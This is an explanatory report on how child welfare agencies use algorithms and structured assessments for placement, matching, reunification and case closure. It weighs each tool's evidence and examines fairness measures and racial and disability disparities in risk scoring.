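When an agency places a child in a qualified residential treatment program, the Family First Prevention Services Act requires a "qualified individual" to assess whether a family could meet the child's needs instead, and a court must approve the placement, as Child Welfare Monitor explains. If the assessor doesn't find residential care appropriate, the state has to pay for it without federal help. Residential care in Ohio cost about $88,000 a year in 2017.

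### When the team and the algorithm disagree

The main evidence on whether such recommendations are any good comes from Illinois. *Patterns of out-of-home placement decision-making in child welfare*, by Chor, McClelland and colleagues, compared two ways of making placement decisions there. In one, a team of professionals from several disciplines discussed the child and chose a placement. In the other, an algorithm applied rules like those above to the child's CANS ratings.

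Placement records from four years, 3,911 of them, show how children did afterward. Where the team's choice matched the algorithm's, children's well-being consistently improved, whatever the type of placement. Where the two differed, the results were more mixed:

| Team's choice compared with the algorithm's | Children's condition at the start | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Less restrictive | Milder problems | Less improvement than with a matching placement |
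| More restrictive | More severe problems | Fewer clear improvements than with a matching placement |

These results don't show that teams should have followed the algorithm. Children with milder problems have less room to improve, and children with very high ratings tend to look better at the next assessment partly because they were first assessed at a bad time. The teams also knew things that weren't in the ratings. If a team sent a boy to residential treatment against the algorithm's recommendation, he may have had a problem that would have slowed his progress anywhere. Teams may also have chosen some of the less restrictive placements only because the recommended program was full.

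John Lyons, who developed CANS, also co-wrote the comparison of the two methods, and the state's child welfare department paid for the research on outcomes. The results are good enough to justify a second look when a team and the algorithm disagree, but not to require the team to follow the algorithm, because nobody assigned children to placements at random. An agency could get better evidence by showing the recommendation to some teams and not to others, much as Larimer County did with its hotline score.

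### When the ratings set foster parents' pay

The Illinois results depend on caseworkers giving honest ratings, and they sometimes have a reason not to. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a midwestern agency that served about 900 families, where they attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people. The agency is probably in Wisconsin, since the lead author worked in Milwaukee and the state department has the same name as Wisconsin's.

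The state had begun to use CANS to calculate foster parents' pay as well as the level of care. This made sense because a child with serious problems takes more of a foster parent's time. But 17 of the 20 people interviewed knew CANS as the "rate-setting tool," and one supervisor complained that it "has become all about the rate." When foster parents thought the rate was too low, caseworkers raised the child's scores until the software produced a higher rate.

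The six-month reassessment made this worse. If foster parents took a boy to therapy every week and he stopped getting into fights, his scores fell and so did their pay. Caseworkers were supposed to interview teachers and others who knew the child, but with high caseloads they often spoke only to the foster parents, who had a financial reason to describe the child's behavior as bad. The agency also judged caseworkers partly on whether they finished the form on time.

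A caseworker who inflates a score may still be doing the right thing for a child whose foster parents would otherwise give him up, because another move can do lasting damage. But the inflated ratings stay in the record. In the example above, raising the girl's scores for anger and misbehavior to get her foster parents more money would also make her look like a candidate for residential care and hide her progress. That is a problem for researchers who use repeated CANS ratings to judge whether a placement is working.

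These interviews show that workers raised scores, but not how often or by how much. An agency could measure this by having a certified rater score a sample of the same children without knowing the payment rate. It could also weaken the incentive by guaranteeing that the foster parents' rate won't fall for a year after a child improves.

Eight of the 20 did find the first CANS assessment useful as a baseline. Staff were much happier with Seven Essential Ingredients, a tool in which a team discusses and scores the child's and caregiver's progress in seven areas, such as relationships and the ability to calm down. The agency's leaders refused to combine the seven scores into one number because they expected people to manipulate it. Nobody's pay depends on these scores, which probably explains much of the difference in how staff viewed the two tools. Seven Essential Ingredients doesn't recommend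 a level of care, so it couldn't simply replace CANS.

### Matching children to foster homes in Kansas

A level of care narrows the search but doesn't determine which home to choose. A Level 3 foster home might have a large dog, a toddler or foster parents who work nights, and any of these could rule it out for a particular child. Few researchers have tried to model this choice. Of the 50 papers in the 2020 review, only four used facts such as foster parents' income or occupation, two used their preferences, and one used how their earlier placements had gone.

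TFI Family Services, a Kansas child welfare agency, developed a matching system called Every Child a Priority (ECAP). Placement workers use it to compare a child's needs and characteristics with what each foster family can offer and prefers. *Assessing Risk of Placement Instability to Aid Foster Care Placement Decision Making* (Moore, McDonald and Cronbaugh-Auld, 2016) describes a web-based system, apparently ECAP, that starts with an assessment of the child to indicate the level of care. The paper also notes that agencies often credit matching with making placements last, although little research exists to guide matching.

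TFI asked two University of Kansas researchers, Terry Moore and Tom McDonald, to test ECAP. They found that children placed with its help moved 22 percent less often and reached permanent homes 53 days sooner than children placed without it, according to the university's *KU-backed software expanding to match children, adoptive families*. The Kansas City public radio station KCUR (2014) reported a 23 percent gain in stability, probably from the same research.

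That would be a large benefit, but workers may have used ECAP for the children who were easier to place. A worker who has time can compare many families in the software, while one who urgently needs a bed for a teenager late at night calls whoever might answer. That teenager would be more likely to move again whether or not the worker used ECAP. The university also had a stake in the result, since its business center helped to commercialize ECAP in 2014 through a company it created with TFI. The finding is promising, but it needs a trial that randomly assigns which placements are made with ECAP's help.

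### Family-Match and adoption

INFORMS's *The U.S. Foster Care System* calls an adoption agency's search family-driven when the agency emails prospective parents about a child and waits for replies, and caseworker-driven when a caseworker looks through registered families. In a family-driven search, a toddler may get hundreds of replies that somebody has to read, while a fifteen-year-old with a disability may get none. A caseworker-driven search can help the fifteen-year-old, but the families it finds haven't yet expressed interest in that child.

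Family-Match is the best-known tool for matching children with adoptive families. Thea Ramirez, a former social worker who runs the nonprofit Adoption-Share, built it with Gian Gonzaga, who had managed the algorithms at the dating site eHarmony. Ramirez said its compatibility score could predict long-term success, according to *Inspired by online dating, AI tool for adoption matchmaking* (2023), an Associated Press investigation carried by FBC News.

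The investigation found that Family-Match had limited results. According to the version in the Taipei Times (2023), Virginia and Georgia dropped the tool after trials that produced only one or two adoptions a year, and Tennessee ended its pilot before rollout because of technical problems. Social workers in Florida, Georgia and Virginia said that the tool often led them to families who weren't willing to adopt the child. Connie Going, a Florida social worker whose own adoption story Ramirez has called the inspiration for Family-Match, said the tool gave waiting parents false hope.

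Florida's agencies were more positive, and said the tool gave them a wider pool of families. In its Family-Match (2022) information sheet, Adoption-Share reported 700 matches, 400 placements and 310 adoptions in Florida by March 2022. So fewer than half the matches had led to an adoption by then, though some were presumably still in progress.

It's hard to say how many of the 310 children would have found parents without the tool. Adoption-Share (2022) assumes in its slides that none would have, because these were children "who most workers thought would never be adopted." Workers can be too pessimistic, so some probably would have. The VOA Learning English headline *Investigation Finds AI Tool Does Not Improve Adoptions* is also too strong. One or two adoptions a year is a disappointing total for a state, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the tool made a difference.

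Counting adoptions also can't test Ramirez's claim that the score predicts whether a family will stay together. To test that claim, researchers would have to follow adoptive families for years and check whether those with high scores broke up less often than those with low ones.

Florida's better results may have a simpler explanation. According to Adoption-Share's slides, 47 percent of the adoptions were outside the placing agency's own area. Florida's privatized system has many local agencies, and until the state changed its formula in 2020, each lost some credit with the state when a child went to a family elsewhere. A shared list of families, combined with a formula that doesn't penalize agencies for using it, could have produced many of these adoptions even if the compatibility score were worthless.

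### Too few homes to choose from

A matching tool can only choose among homes with a free bed. Suppose each open home has a 20 percent chance of suiting a particular child, and a perfect tool always finds a suitable home if there is one.

| Open homes | Chance of a good fit if the worker picks at random | Chance of a good fit with a perfect tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 49% |
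| 10 | 20% | 89% |

Even a perfect tool for choosing among foster homes can't help when only one is open. Shortages also make it hard to follow recommendations about the level of care. Half the people whom Saxena and colleagues interviewed in the Midwest said the agency could seldom follow the CANS recommendation because it didn't have enough good foster homes.

In November 2018, Kansas hired a company to build a live database of every licensed foster home and residential bed, according to OPEN MINDS's *Kansas DCF Awards Foster Care Placement Matching System Contract* (2018). Such a database saves workers from phoning one agency after another. But 100 Kansas children still spent nights in offices and other unsuitable places in 2024, on more than 200 occasions in all, Little Apple Post (2025) reported. About 83 percent of those occasions were in the Wichita area.

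The shortage is worst for certain children. Researchers at Chapin Hall, at the University of Chicago, told Kansas legislators that the state's system wasn't equipped for the number of young people with serious behavioral health problems, according to News From The States' *Kansas foster care placement instability driven by older youths*. A county could have thirty empty beds in homes that take small children and nowhere to place a sixteen-year-old who sets fires. Better matching won't help him, although it might keep a scarce specialist home from going to a child who could have lived elsewhere.

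Even when no available placement matches the recommendation, caseworkers can record the level of care the child needed, the level the child got and the reason for any difference. The agency can then count the homes it lacks and recruit for those. Researchers could also use these records to tell whether professionals disagreed with the recommendation or had no bed available, which is difficult with the Illinois records. In September 2026 the House was considering a bill on finding more foster families (Murph, 2026, *Congress may take action to help find foster families in Alabama*).

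### Tools in use in 2026

CANS is the most widespread of these tools. Agencies in all 50 states use it in some form, and California's counties have adopted it, but many of these agencies may use it only to plan services. Wisconsin still publishes its level-of-care rules. Wisconsin DCF's *Decision Support Model Based on the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths* (2023) sets out the rules for children under five. Researchers are also exploring machine-learning models to help keep placements from breaking down (Chor, Luo and colleagues, *Exploring Machine Learning to Support Decision-Making for Placement Stabilization and Preservation*, 2025).

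The evidence on matching tools is older, so some of these arrangements may have ended. ECAP was in use in seven states in 2019, when Maine chose it for its whole adoption program. Family-Match had contracts or agreements in Florida, Georgia and Virginia in late 2023. Georgia had resumed using it that July, and the nonprofit Adoption-Share was providing it for free. Florida had just given Adoption-Share a $350,000 contract, and the state's health department had hired it to build another algorithm, for children with the most severe medical needs.

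Federal encouragement has so far led to a new pilot in Indiana, which has no results yet. The state's child welfare agency has begun a three-year, $600,000 federal project to build an algorithm that matches foster children with families, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). Officials expect AI to play a part, despite barriers inside the agency, and advocates have raised concerns about bias, privacy and human oversight. At Ohio's 2017 prices, the project costs about as much as a year of residential care for seven children, so it wouldn't have to prevent many such placements to pay for itself. But Indiana wants to place children faster while its pool of foster homes is shrinking, and an algorithm can do less when fewer homes are open.

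## Deciding on reunification and closing a case

While a child lives with relatives or a foster family, the agency and the court have to keep deciding whether the child can go home. The Children's Bureau's *Supporting Reunification* describes this as a legal process that a court oversees, and a return usually depends on the parent completing a case plan, which sets out what has to change. According to the California Department of Social Services' *Family Reunification and Pathways to Permanency*, the agency must make "reasonable efforts" to provide services that address the problem that led to the removal, and it must also prepare a second plan, such as adoption or guardianship, in case reunification fails.

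In several states, caseworkers use the SDM reunification assessment to prepare their recommendations. Evident Change's 2026 manual for Arkansas includes a reunification assessment, and the Delaware Division of Family Services' *Policy 307 Reunification Reassessment (SDM®)* (2026) adopts the SDM procedures.

### How California's assessment works

California's *Reunification Reassessment* definitions (2023) divide the assessment into reunification risk, visits and safety. The worker then uses the results in a decision tree.

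Reunification risk depends on only three facts: the family's risk level after the most recent investigation, whether the agency has substantiated a new report since then or since the last review, and the parent's progress on the case plan. Progress means changed behavior, so a father who has attended every anger management class but still screams at his son during visits has made little. If there are two caregivers, the worker scores the one who has changed less.

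Parents can be rated worse for things outside their control. If nobody completed the original risk assessment, the household's risk level starts at "high." The lowest progress rating covers parents who haven't changed because of a "failure or inability to participate," which could include a mother who has spent six months on a waiting list for drug treatment.

The worker can partly correct for this, because a discretionary override at this stage can lower the risk level by one step as well as raise it. The stated reason is that the worker has known the household for at least six months by then. Bosk wanted workers to be able to lower the level at the initial assessment too. The policy overrides to "very high" still apply, but only until the person responsible completes treatment.

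The worker divides the number of visits completed by the number available. Parents need to complete at least 65 percent, and the visits must go well, with the parent noticing what the child needs and setting limits. A visit that the parent cuts noticeably short counts as missed, but one that fell through because the agency's driver didn't come is left out of the calculation. If the agency still supervises every visit for the child's safety, it won't consider a return.

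The safety part resembles the assessment at removal and has the same three possible findings. The worker reviews the original threats, records how the family resolved each one and looks for new ones. Broadly, the decision tree leads to the child's return home if the risk has fallen far enough, the visits are adequate and the home is safe or safe with a plan. Otherwise, it leads to more reunification services or a new permanency goal, such as adoption.

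### One family at two reviews

Suppose the invented family from the first section lives in California. The boy is six, and his sister was under two at removal. The points below are illustrative, with 2 or 3 counting as moderate risk and 4 as high.

| | Six months | Eleven months |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level after the investigation | High (4) | High (4) |
| New substantiated report | No (0) | No (0) |
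| Mother's progress | Some new behavior (−1) | Meets all goals consistently (−2) |
| Reunification risk | 3, moderate | 2, moderate |
| Visits completed | 18 of 22 (82 percent) | 23 of 25 (92 percent) |
| Quality of visits | Adequate | Adequate |
| Safety | Unsafe | Safe with plan |
| Recommendation | Continue services | Return home |

At six months the mother is in treatment and doing well with the children, but she relapsed ten weeks ago and lives alone, so nobody would be there to look after a toddler if she relapsed again. By eleven months she has finished treatment and the grandmother has moved in permanently.

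The agency had scheduled 30 visits in the first six months, but its driver failed to bring the children to eight of them. If the worker had counted those eight against the mother, she would have completed 60 percent, and her visits would have been rated inadequate.

The six-month recommendation is also more complicated than the table shows, because California has separate trees for children who were under three at removal and for older children. The tree for younger children can lead to a new permanency goal by the six-month hearing. If it does so for the girl, the worker can override it and continue services when reunification within another six months is probable. That judgment depends on whether the mother has visited regularly, made substantial progress and shown that she can complete her plan and care for the child. Without the override, the worker would have to decide whether to treat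 the children as a sibling group. Treating them as a group would also change the boy's recommendation to a new permanent home, because of his sister's age.

### Reunification without a risk score

At this stage, North Carolina uses an SDM assessment that has no risk score. Under the North Carolina Division of Social Services' *SDM Reunification Assessment Policy and Procedures Manual* (2026), a worker recommends a trial home visit if the home is safe or safe with a plan, the parent shows changed behavior at least "sometimes," and family visits are successful or improving. If any of these conditions is not met, the worker considers a new goal for a child who has been in care for nine consecutive months or for 12 of the last 22 months, and otherwise continues with reunification.

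At six months, the invented family would get "continue" for both children, and the worker would not need an override for the girl. But if the home were still unsafe at eleven months, the worker would have to consider a new goal for both.

Workers in North Carolina judge missed visits by their effect on the child instead of by a percentage, so they can make allowances for a mother who misses a few visits but phones every night. But the lowest rating for consistency also includes cases in which the child doesn't want to visit. A mother who comes every week to see a fifteen-year-old who refuses to see her would need an override to get credit for coming.

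Workers use the North Carolina Family Assessment Scale for Reunification to rate areas of family life, including how ambivalent the parent and child are about living together again, on a scale from clear strength to serious problem. It gives a fuller picture of what to work on than the SDM assessment does, but its ratings don't feed into a decision tree.

### What the judge decides

The judge doesn't have to accept the agency's recommendation, and may be considering a different question. A mother can complete every service on her case plan and still get a poor progress rating because her behavior hasn't changed. Her lawyer can argue that she did what the court ordered, or that the agency never found her a place in treatment and so didn't make reasonable efforts. An SDM form has no item for the agency's efforts.

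Federal law also requires a state, with exceptions, to seek to end parents' rights once a child has been in foster care for 15 of the last 22 months. California's form includes the same period as a reason to override "continue services." A mother who needs eighteen months to recover from an addiction may run out of time while her scores are improving.

### Reassessing risk before closing a case

When the children are at home, the agency has to decide when to close the case. The initial risk scale is of limited use because so many of its items never change. The Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *C5.13 Structured Decision Making (SDM™) Reunification and Risk Re-Assessments* describes a reassessment that keeps some of the original items and adds others about progress on the case plan. The reassessment is meant to show whether risk has fallen enough to close the case.

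The homeless mother from the section on risk scales scored 7 points for neglect. Six months later, on a hypothetical reassessment form, her earlier investigation and case might add 2 points regardless of her progress since. If she has found an apartment, stayed off drugs and met her goals, the other items add nothing, and her score of 2 supports closing the case. If she has relapsed and stopped seeing her caseworker, the other items might add 4 points, and her score of 6 would keep the case open.

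In North Carolina, a worker starts a closure guide ten days after a trial home visit begins. The worker can move toward closure only if the finding is "safe." If a family is safe only because of a safety plan, the case stays open, which makes sense because the agency would not check on the plan after closure.

### What evaluations have found

The main test of SDM in foster care took place in Michigan. CrimeSolutions' *Structured Decision Making (SDM)*, a federal review of the evidence, reports that Johnson and Wagner (2005) compared nine counties that piloted the system with nine similar counties that didn't. They followed 841 children in the pilot counties and 871 in the others. All had entered care between April 1998 and September 1999 with a goal of returning home. After 15 months, 68.6 percent of the pilot group and 61 percent of the comparison group had reached permanency, a statistically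 significant difference.

The pilot counties had been slightly behind before SDM, with 60.1 percent of children in a permanent placement within 15 months compared with 64.1 percent elsewhere, so it's unlikely that they were simply better all along. But only 18 percent of the pilot children were African American, compared with 44 percent of the comparison children. The researchers adjusted for case characteristics, but a gap that large is hard to adjust for completely.

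Besides children who went home, "permanency" included children who were legally free for adoption but not yet adopted, and children with a permanent foster care agreement. The counties adopted the reunification form as part of a larger system that included needs assessments and a way of measuring workloads, so the form may have contributed only part of the gain.

Faster exits would be a poor result if more children came back into care. Johnson, Caskey and Wagner (2002), in *Addendum to the Evaluation of Michigan's Foster Care Structured Decision Making*, reported fewer re-entries in the pilot sites, while CrimeSolutions reports no significant difference during the year after reunification. Both can be true if the difference was too small to rule out chance. It is reasonable to conclude that children in the pilot counties reached permanency sooner, with no sign of more re-entries. SDM's developer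 employed the researchers, and nobody seems to have repeated the study elsewhere.

Wagner and Bogie (2010), in *California Department of Social Services Validation of the SDM Reunification Reassessment*, compared the reassessment's findings with later reunification and re-entry in 17 California counties and concluded that it predicted both. However, workers were much more likely to have completed it for children who stayed in care a long time, so the result may not apply to children who go home within a few months.

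Predicting reunification is also a weak test, because the worker who completes the form usually makes the recommendation to the court as well. If workers follow the form, its results will match what happens to children even if the form is poor. Re-entry into foster care is a better test, but also a flawed one.

### The children who don't go home

An agency can't calculate how often its "unsafe" findings were wrong, because only a child who has returned home can re-enter care. Suppose an agency reviews 100 children, returns 60, and keeps 40 in care because it finds their homes unsafe. If six of the 60 are back in care within a year, the re-entry rate is 10 percent. Nobody knows what would have happened to the other 40, so if the agency had returned all 100, the number of re-entries could have been anywhere from 6 to 46.

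A mistaken decision to keep a child in foster care is very hard to detect, because the child stays with the foster family and the records look the same as if the decision had been right. This is less of a problem at the hotline, where a screened-out family can be reported again.

The missing outcomes can also bias a model. Among parents with a drug problem, workers mostly return children to those who have recovered well. A model fitted to data on the returned children could estimate that a drug problem barely raises the chance of re-entry, and would then greatly underestimate the risk when parents are still using.

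Parents who completed 64 percent of their visits are probably much like those who completed 66 percent, but only the second group meets California's threshold. If their children go home more often as a result, researchers could fairly estimate the effect of reunification on families near the threshold by comparing how the two groups of children do later. The comparison would fail if workers adjusted the visit count to get the answer they wanted, and it wouldn't reveal much about families far below the threshold.

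An agency can lower its re-entry rate by returning only the easiest cases, so a low rate doesn't prove that its decisions are good. Oregon's rate has fallen to 5.7 percent, close to the 5.6 percent target, according to Right Now Oregon's *Oregon Department of Human Services publishes first child welfare report* (2026). The same report raised serious concerns about the safety of children in foster care there, so a child kept in care to avoid a re-entry may not be safer.

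### Models that predict re-entry or exit

Suppose a predictive risk model had the same recall and false-positive rate as the ten-family example in the first section. At a re-entry rate like Oregon's, its precision would be about 12 percent. An agency that kept every flagged child in care would keep about seven children there needlessly for each re-entry it prevented.

Under a federal funding waiver in the 2010s, Wisconsin used a model that predicted re-entry into foster care to choose families for a year of support after their children came home. Those waivers ended in 2019, and there is no clear public evidence that any state now uses a re-entry model to decide whether children should return home. The California and North Carolina assessments rely on caseworkers' answers.

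Ahn, Gil and Putnam-Hornstein (2021), in *Predicting youth at high risk of aging out of foster care using machine learning methods*, used past California records to predict which young people would leave care as adults without a permanent family. Such a model largely avoids the problem of unseen outcomes, because the agency eventually records how nearly every child leaves. But it predicts how the system will handle a case, not whether returning the child home would be safe. A high score would justify searching harder for relatives, but not giving up on finding a family. The study tested a method on old data rather than a tool that caseworkers use.

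### Reading case notes with a language model

Much of the evidence about a parent's progress is in caseworkers' notes, and a worker who inherits a case may have hundreds of pages to read. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian study, tried using software to follow progress in the notes of a large child welfare agency. The agency worried that some families stayed involved with it longer than necessary.

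The researchers used BERTopic, which groups passages on similar subjects, to compare the goals in families' service plans with the subjects in the notes. They then had Llama 3.1, a language model, pick out the notes relevant to those goals, and checked its choices against their own labels. They ran the model locally, as an agency could, which kept the families' records private.

They concluded that the software could help workers notice gaps, such as a goal that no recent note mentions. It failed to detect changes that only a social worker's judgment would recognize, which is where practitioners most wanted help. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better, but they would still be limited to what the worker wrote down. If the notes record that a father attended ten parenting classes but never describe how he behaves with his son, no model could determine from them whether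 he has changed.

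## Checking for unequal treatment and giving families recourse

A mother whose case runs from the hotline to reunification may get a hotline score, several safety findings and two or three risk levels. Any of these can be wrong more often for some kinds of families than for others. An agency can check for this in its own records, but it first has to decide what "equal" means, and the obvious definitions can't all be met at once.

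### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose a model scores two groups of 1,000 children, with removal within two years as its target outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 200 | 100 |
| Children flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, with a removal | 120 | 48 |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |
| Recall | 60% | 48% |
| False-positive rate | 180 of 800, or 22.5% | 72 of 900, or 8% |

Precision is the same in both groups, so a worker can read a flag the same way for any child. But among children who stayed at home, the share the model wrongly flagged was nearly three times as high in group A as in group B.

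At a precision of 40 percent, every correct flag comes with 1.5 wrong ones. Group A has more removals to find, so it gets more correct flags and more wrong ones too, and the wrong ones fall on a smaller number of children. If *b* is the share of a group that has the outcome, then:

false-positive rate = recall × [(1 − precision) / precision] × [b / (1 − b)]

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different values of *b*, their false-positive rates must differ, unless every flag is correct or the model catches no removals. For example, if the model had caught 60 percent of the removals in group B, as it did in group A, group B's false-positive rate would have been 10 percent, still less than half of group A's.

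The agency could raise the threshold for group A until the model wrongly flagged only 8 percent, or 64 children. The model might then flag 78 of the 200 removals instead of 120, and its precision in that group would rise to 55 percent. The false-positive rates would match, but precision would still differ between the groups, and two children with the same score could get different treatment because of their group.

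Which measure matters most depends on what the agency does with a flag. If the agency sends an investigator, the main harm is to families flagged by mistake, so it should compare false-positive rates, and group A is worse off. If the agency offers a housing voucher, the main harm is to families the model misses, so it should compare recall, and group B is worse off because the model misses 52 percent of its removals and only 40 percent of group A's. Agencies often describe an extra review or a home visit as help, while the family experiences it as surveillance. One way to classify such a flag is to ask whether most families would accept the review or visit if they had the choice.

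Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 parents and social workers about three definitions of fairness. Participants slightly preferred equal error rates across groups to ignoring traits such as race or flagging the same share of every group. When they compared individual cases, they seldom agreed on which families deserved the same treatment. Twelve interviews can't settle which definition a county should use, but they suggest that no single definition will be acceptable to everyone.

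### How old decisions enter the data

All the measures in the table use removal to stand for whether a child was in danger, but removals depend partly on the agency's habits. If the agency removes children from group A twice as often as other children in equal danger, the table looks the same as it would if group A children were in danger twice as often. A model can therefore pass any of these tests and still reproduce an unfair pattern of removals.

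Poverty and surveillance affect the records in a similar way. Bruce Noel, who oversees Allegheny County's call screeners, told the Associated Press that families involved with public systems will get higher scores than white middle-class families who have less contact with those systems (*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, Pulitzer Center, 2022). The county was considering adding private insurance data to capture more about better-off families. That would make the records more even, but the government would have to collect more medical information.

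Tools without machine learning have the same problem. A checklist has no training data, but some of its answers come from the same records. SDM's hotline questions and risk scale, for example, both cover earlier investigations.

ACLU of Washington (2023) gives the example of a parent whose earlier investigation began with a doctor's wrong diagnosis. Correcting errors in the database wouldn't help this parent, because the investigation did happen and the record is accurate. An agency could leave out unsubstantiated investigations, but it would lose some real warnings, since workers often can't prove maltreatment that did occur.

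Researchers also disagree about how much of the racial gap in child welfare comes from bias. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped develop the AFST, co-wrote a paper arguing that maltreatment itself is more common in some racial groups, and she thinks algorithms can help guard against bias in human decisions. A 2021 federal memo described racial disparities at nearly every major decision point. Both accounts could be true, because poverty can make it harder to care for a child and also bring a family to officials' attention. Even if a poor child is in more danger, the agency can't determine from a score whether to open an investigation or help with the rent.

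### The SDM risk scale in Queensland

The most detailed independent test of the SDM risk scale comes from Australia. Jenkins and Tilbury followed 17,851 children whom Queensland investigated in 2018 and counted how many were investigated again within 12 months. Queensland's scale had three levels, and a "high" rating meant a recommendation to intervene. The precision figures and rates of new investigation below are calculated from the study's counts.

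| | Indigenous children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| New investigation | 28% | 21% |
| Rated high risk | 52% | 34% |
| Precision | 33% | 25% |
| Recall | 61% | 41% |
| False-positive rate | 49% | 32% |
| Correct recommendations overall | 54% | 63% |

Among children with no new investigation, the scale had recommended intervening with about half of the Indigenous children and a third of the others. Yet precision was higher for Indigenous children, so someone who looked only at precision might conclude the scale was too lenient with them.

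Jenkins and Tilbury conclude that the scale is less accurate for Indigenous children. The lower share of correct recommendations supports this, but that share depends heavily on how many children the scale flags. A better test is the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, which was about 12 points for Indigenous children and 9 for the others, so the scale did a poor job of telling families apart in both groups. Among those rated "high," the chance of a new investigation was only about 5 points above their group's average. The stronger finding is that the scale put a much heavier burden on Indigenous families.

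The items are part of the reason. Workers recorded 21 of the scale's 28 items significantly more often for Indigenous children. For example, 62 percent of Indigenous children had at least two earlier investigations, compared with 43 percent of other children. Indigenous children were 1.43 times as likely to be investigated again at any given time, and 1.24 times as likely after the researchers accounted for every item. The items explain less than half of the gap, so adjusting the points might not fix the problem.

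Queensland told its workers to consider culture and history when they used the tool, but this made little difference. When the scale recommended intervening, workers opened a case for 37 percent of Indigenous children and 39 percent of other children. When it recommended closure, they opened a case anyway for 6.3 percent of Indigenous children and 5.2 percent of other children. Because workers rejected most "high" ratings, far fewer families faced an intervention than the false-positive rates suggest, but workers' decisions didn't remove the inequality.

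Jenkins and Tilbury also object in principle to judging a family by how similar families have fared. That objection applies to every actuarial tool, however accurate, and to some extent to an experienced worker who thinks "I've seen this before." It's a reason to be careful about which actions a score can trigger, but an agency that accepted it completely couldn't use statistics about families.

Queensland appears to have dropped only the risk scale from Structured Decision Making (SDM). The Queensland Government's policy *Structured Decision Making* (2025), which came into operation in April 2025, still lists SDM's safety assessment and its assessments of parents' and children's needs, but not the risk scale. A radio item, *Structured Decision Management needs to be abolished* (O'Connell, 2024), therefore seems too broad in reporting that Queensland abolished SDM because it disadvantaged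 Indigenous families.

### Equity checks in the United States

The Queensland percentages don't apply directly to American agencies, which use their own cut-offs and serve different populations. Some U.S. studies have found similar rates of repeat involvement for Black and white children. Where the rates are similar, the measures conflict less.

Earlier American validations mostly compared outcomes within each risk level. In Michigan, 28 percent of Black children rated "very high" had a new substantiated report within a year, compared with 30 percent of white children. This compares precision, and the example at the start of this section shows how equal precision can hide a large gap in false positives. Jenkins and Tilbury add that people connected with the scale's developer wrote or co-wrote these validations.

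New Hampshire's more recent validation, described in the section on risk scales, found a clear failure. Evident Change followed families for 18 months after their 2017 assessments and compared those in white households with those in multiracial households.

| Share with a new assessment | White, moderate risk | White, high risk | Multiracial, moderate risk | Multiracial, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
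| Original scale | 40% | 56% | 43% | 42% |
| Revised scale | 42% | 65% | 43% | 54% |

The original scale didn't separate moderate from high risk at all for multiracial families, though it looked accurate for the state as a whole. It also rated more of these families high or very high risk. Evident Change tried hundreds of revised models, and a committee that included parents chose between two finalists.

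The revised scale looks better, but the sample included only 196 multiracial families, and Evident Change used the same sample to test the revisions. Among hundreds of models, a few will separate 196 families well by chance. New Hampshire should check the result on families assessed since the new scale came into use.

An agency also needs to know whether a tool changes what happens to families. In Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) found that racial gaps in screening narrowed after the AFST arrived, even though the model flags a larger share of Black families. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) examined over a million investigations in 121 counties that had adopted models for reviewing open investigations. After adoption, workers confirmed maltreatment less often for Black and Hispanic children and about as often as before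 for white children. They confirmed it more often for high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance.

A county that checked only for racial gaps could therefore report progress while its tool drew more poor families into the system. The extra confirmations of maltreatment might have been correct, since the study measured agencies' decisions and not harm to children. But Eiermann found no fall in later confirmed maltreatment, which is some evidence against a large benefit. The effects varied among counties, so each agency needs to check its own tool's effects.

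### Oregon's correction

In 2018, Oregon introduced a statewide screening tool inspired by Allegheny's. Its model included a statistical correction meant to make errors more even across racial groups. One way to make such a correction is to set a different threshold for each group, as in the example above. This can reduce the gap in false positives, but the agency has to use race to decide which families to investigate, which is legally risky. And if the agency has removed children from one group too readily, a correction that assumes those removals were justified won't fix that problem.

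The state dropped the tool in 2022 amid concerns about its effect on Black families. It had also paused a pilot model for deciding when foster children could go home. Its hotline workers now use SDM's written criteria, which don't produce scores that could differ by race. But the calls still come from the same teachers, doctors and neighbors, so the state would have to compare its screening decisions by race to learn whether the change helped.

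### Disability complaints in Allegheny County

The Hackneys, a couple in suburban Pittsburgh, lost custody of their eight-month-old daughter after she arrived at a hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished. According to an Associated Press story in Youth Today, they and their lawyer believe the AFST may have flagged them because of their disabilities, but the family can't find out because it can't see its score. A malnourished baby would have alarmed any screener, so the tool may have made no difference.

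Several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool in the fall of 2022. According to WESA (2023), two sources said that Justice Department attorneys, citing the Associated Press's reporting, had urged them to file. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that Robin Frank, a family lawyer, filed a complaint for the Hackneys and filed or helped with similar claims involving mental health conditions and addiction for two other families.

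It isn't clear that the Justice Department ever opened a formal investigation into Allegheny County's child welfare algorithm. Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families* makes the strongest claim in its headline, while the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) refers only to "scrutiny" and the ABA Journal reports that the department was considering an investigation. There is no clear public sign of an outcome.

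The county first said it didn't know of any complaints. Its spokesman, Mark Bertolet, later declined to discuss the Hackneys, the federal inquiry or the ACLU's criticism of the data, citing a policy of not commenting on lawsuits, according to KTVZ. The county therefore hasn't answered the main question of why the model needs behavioral health records that, by the ACLU's audit, make little difference to its accuracy, though it could do so without discussing any family's case.

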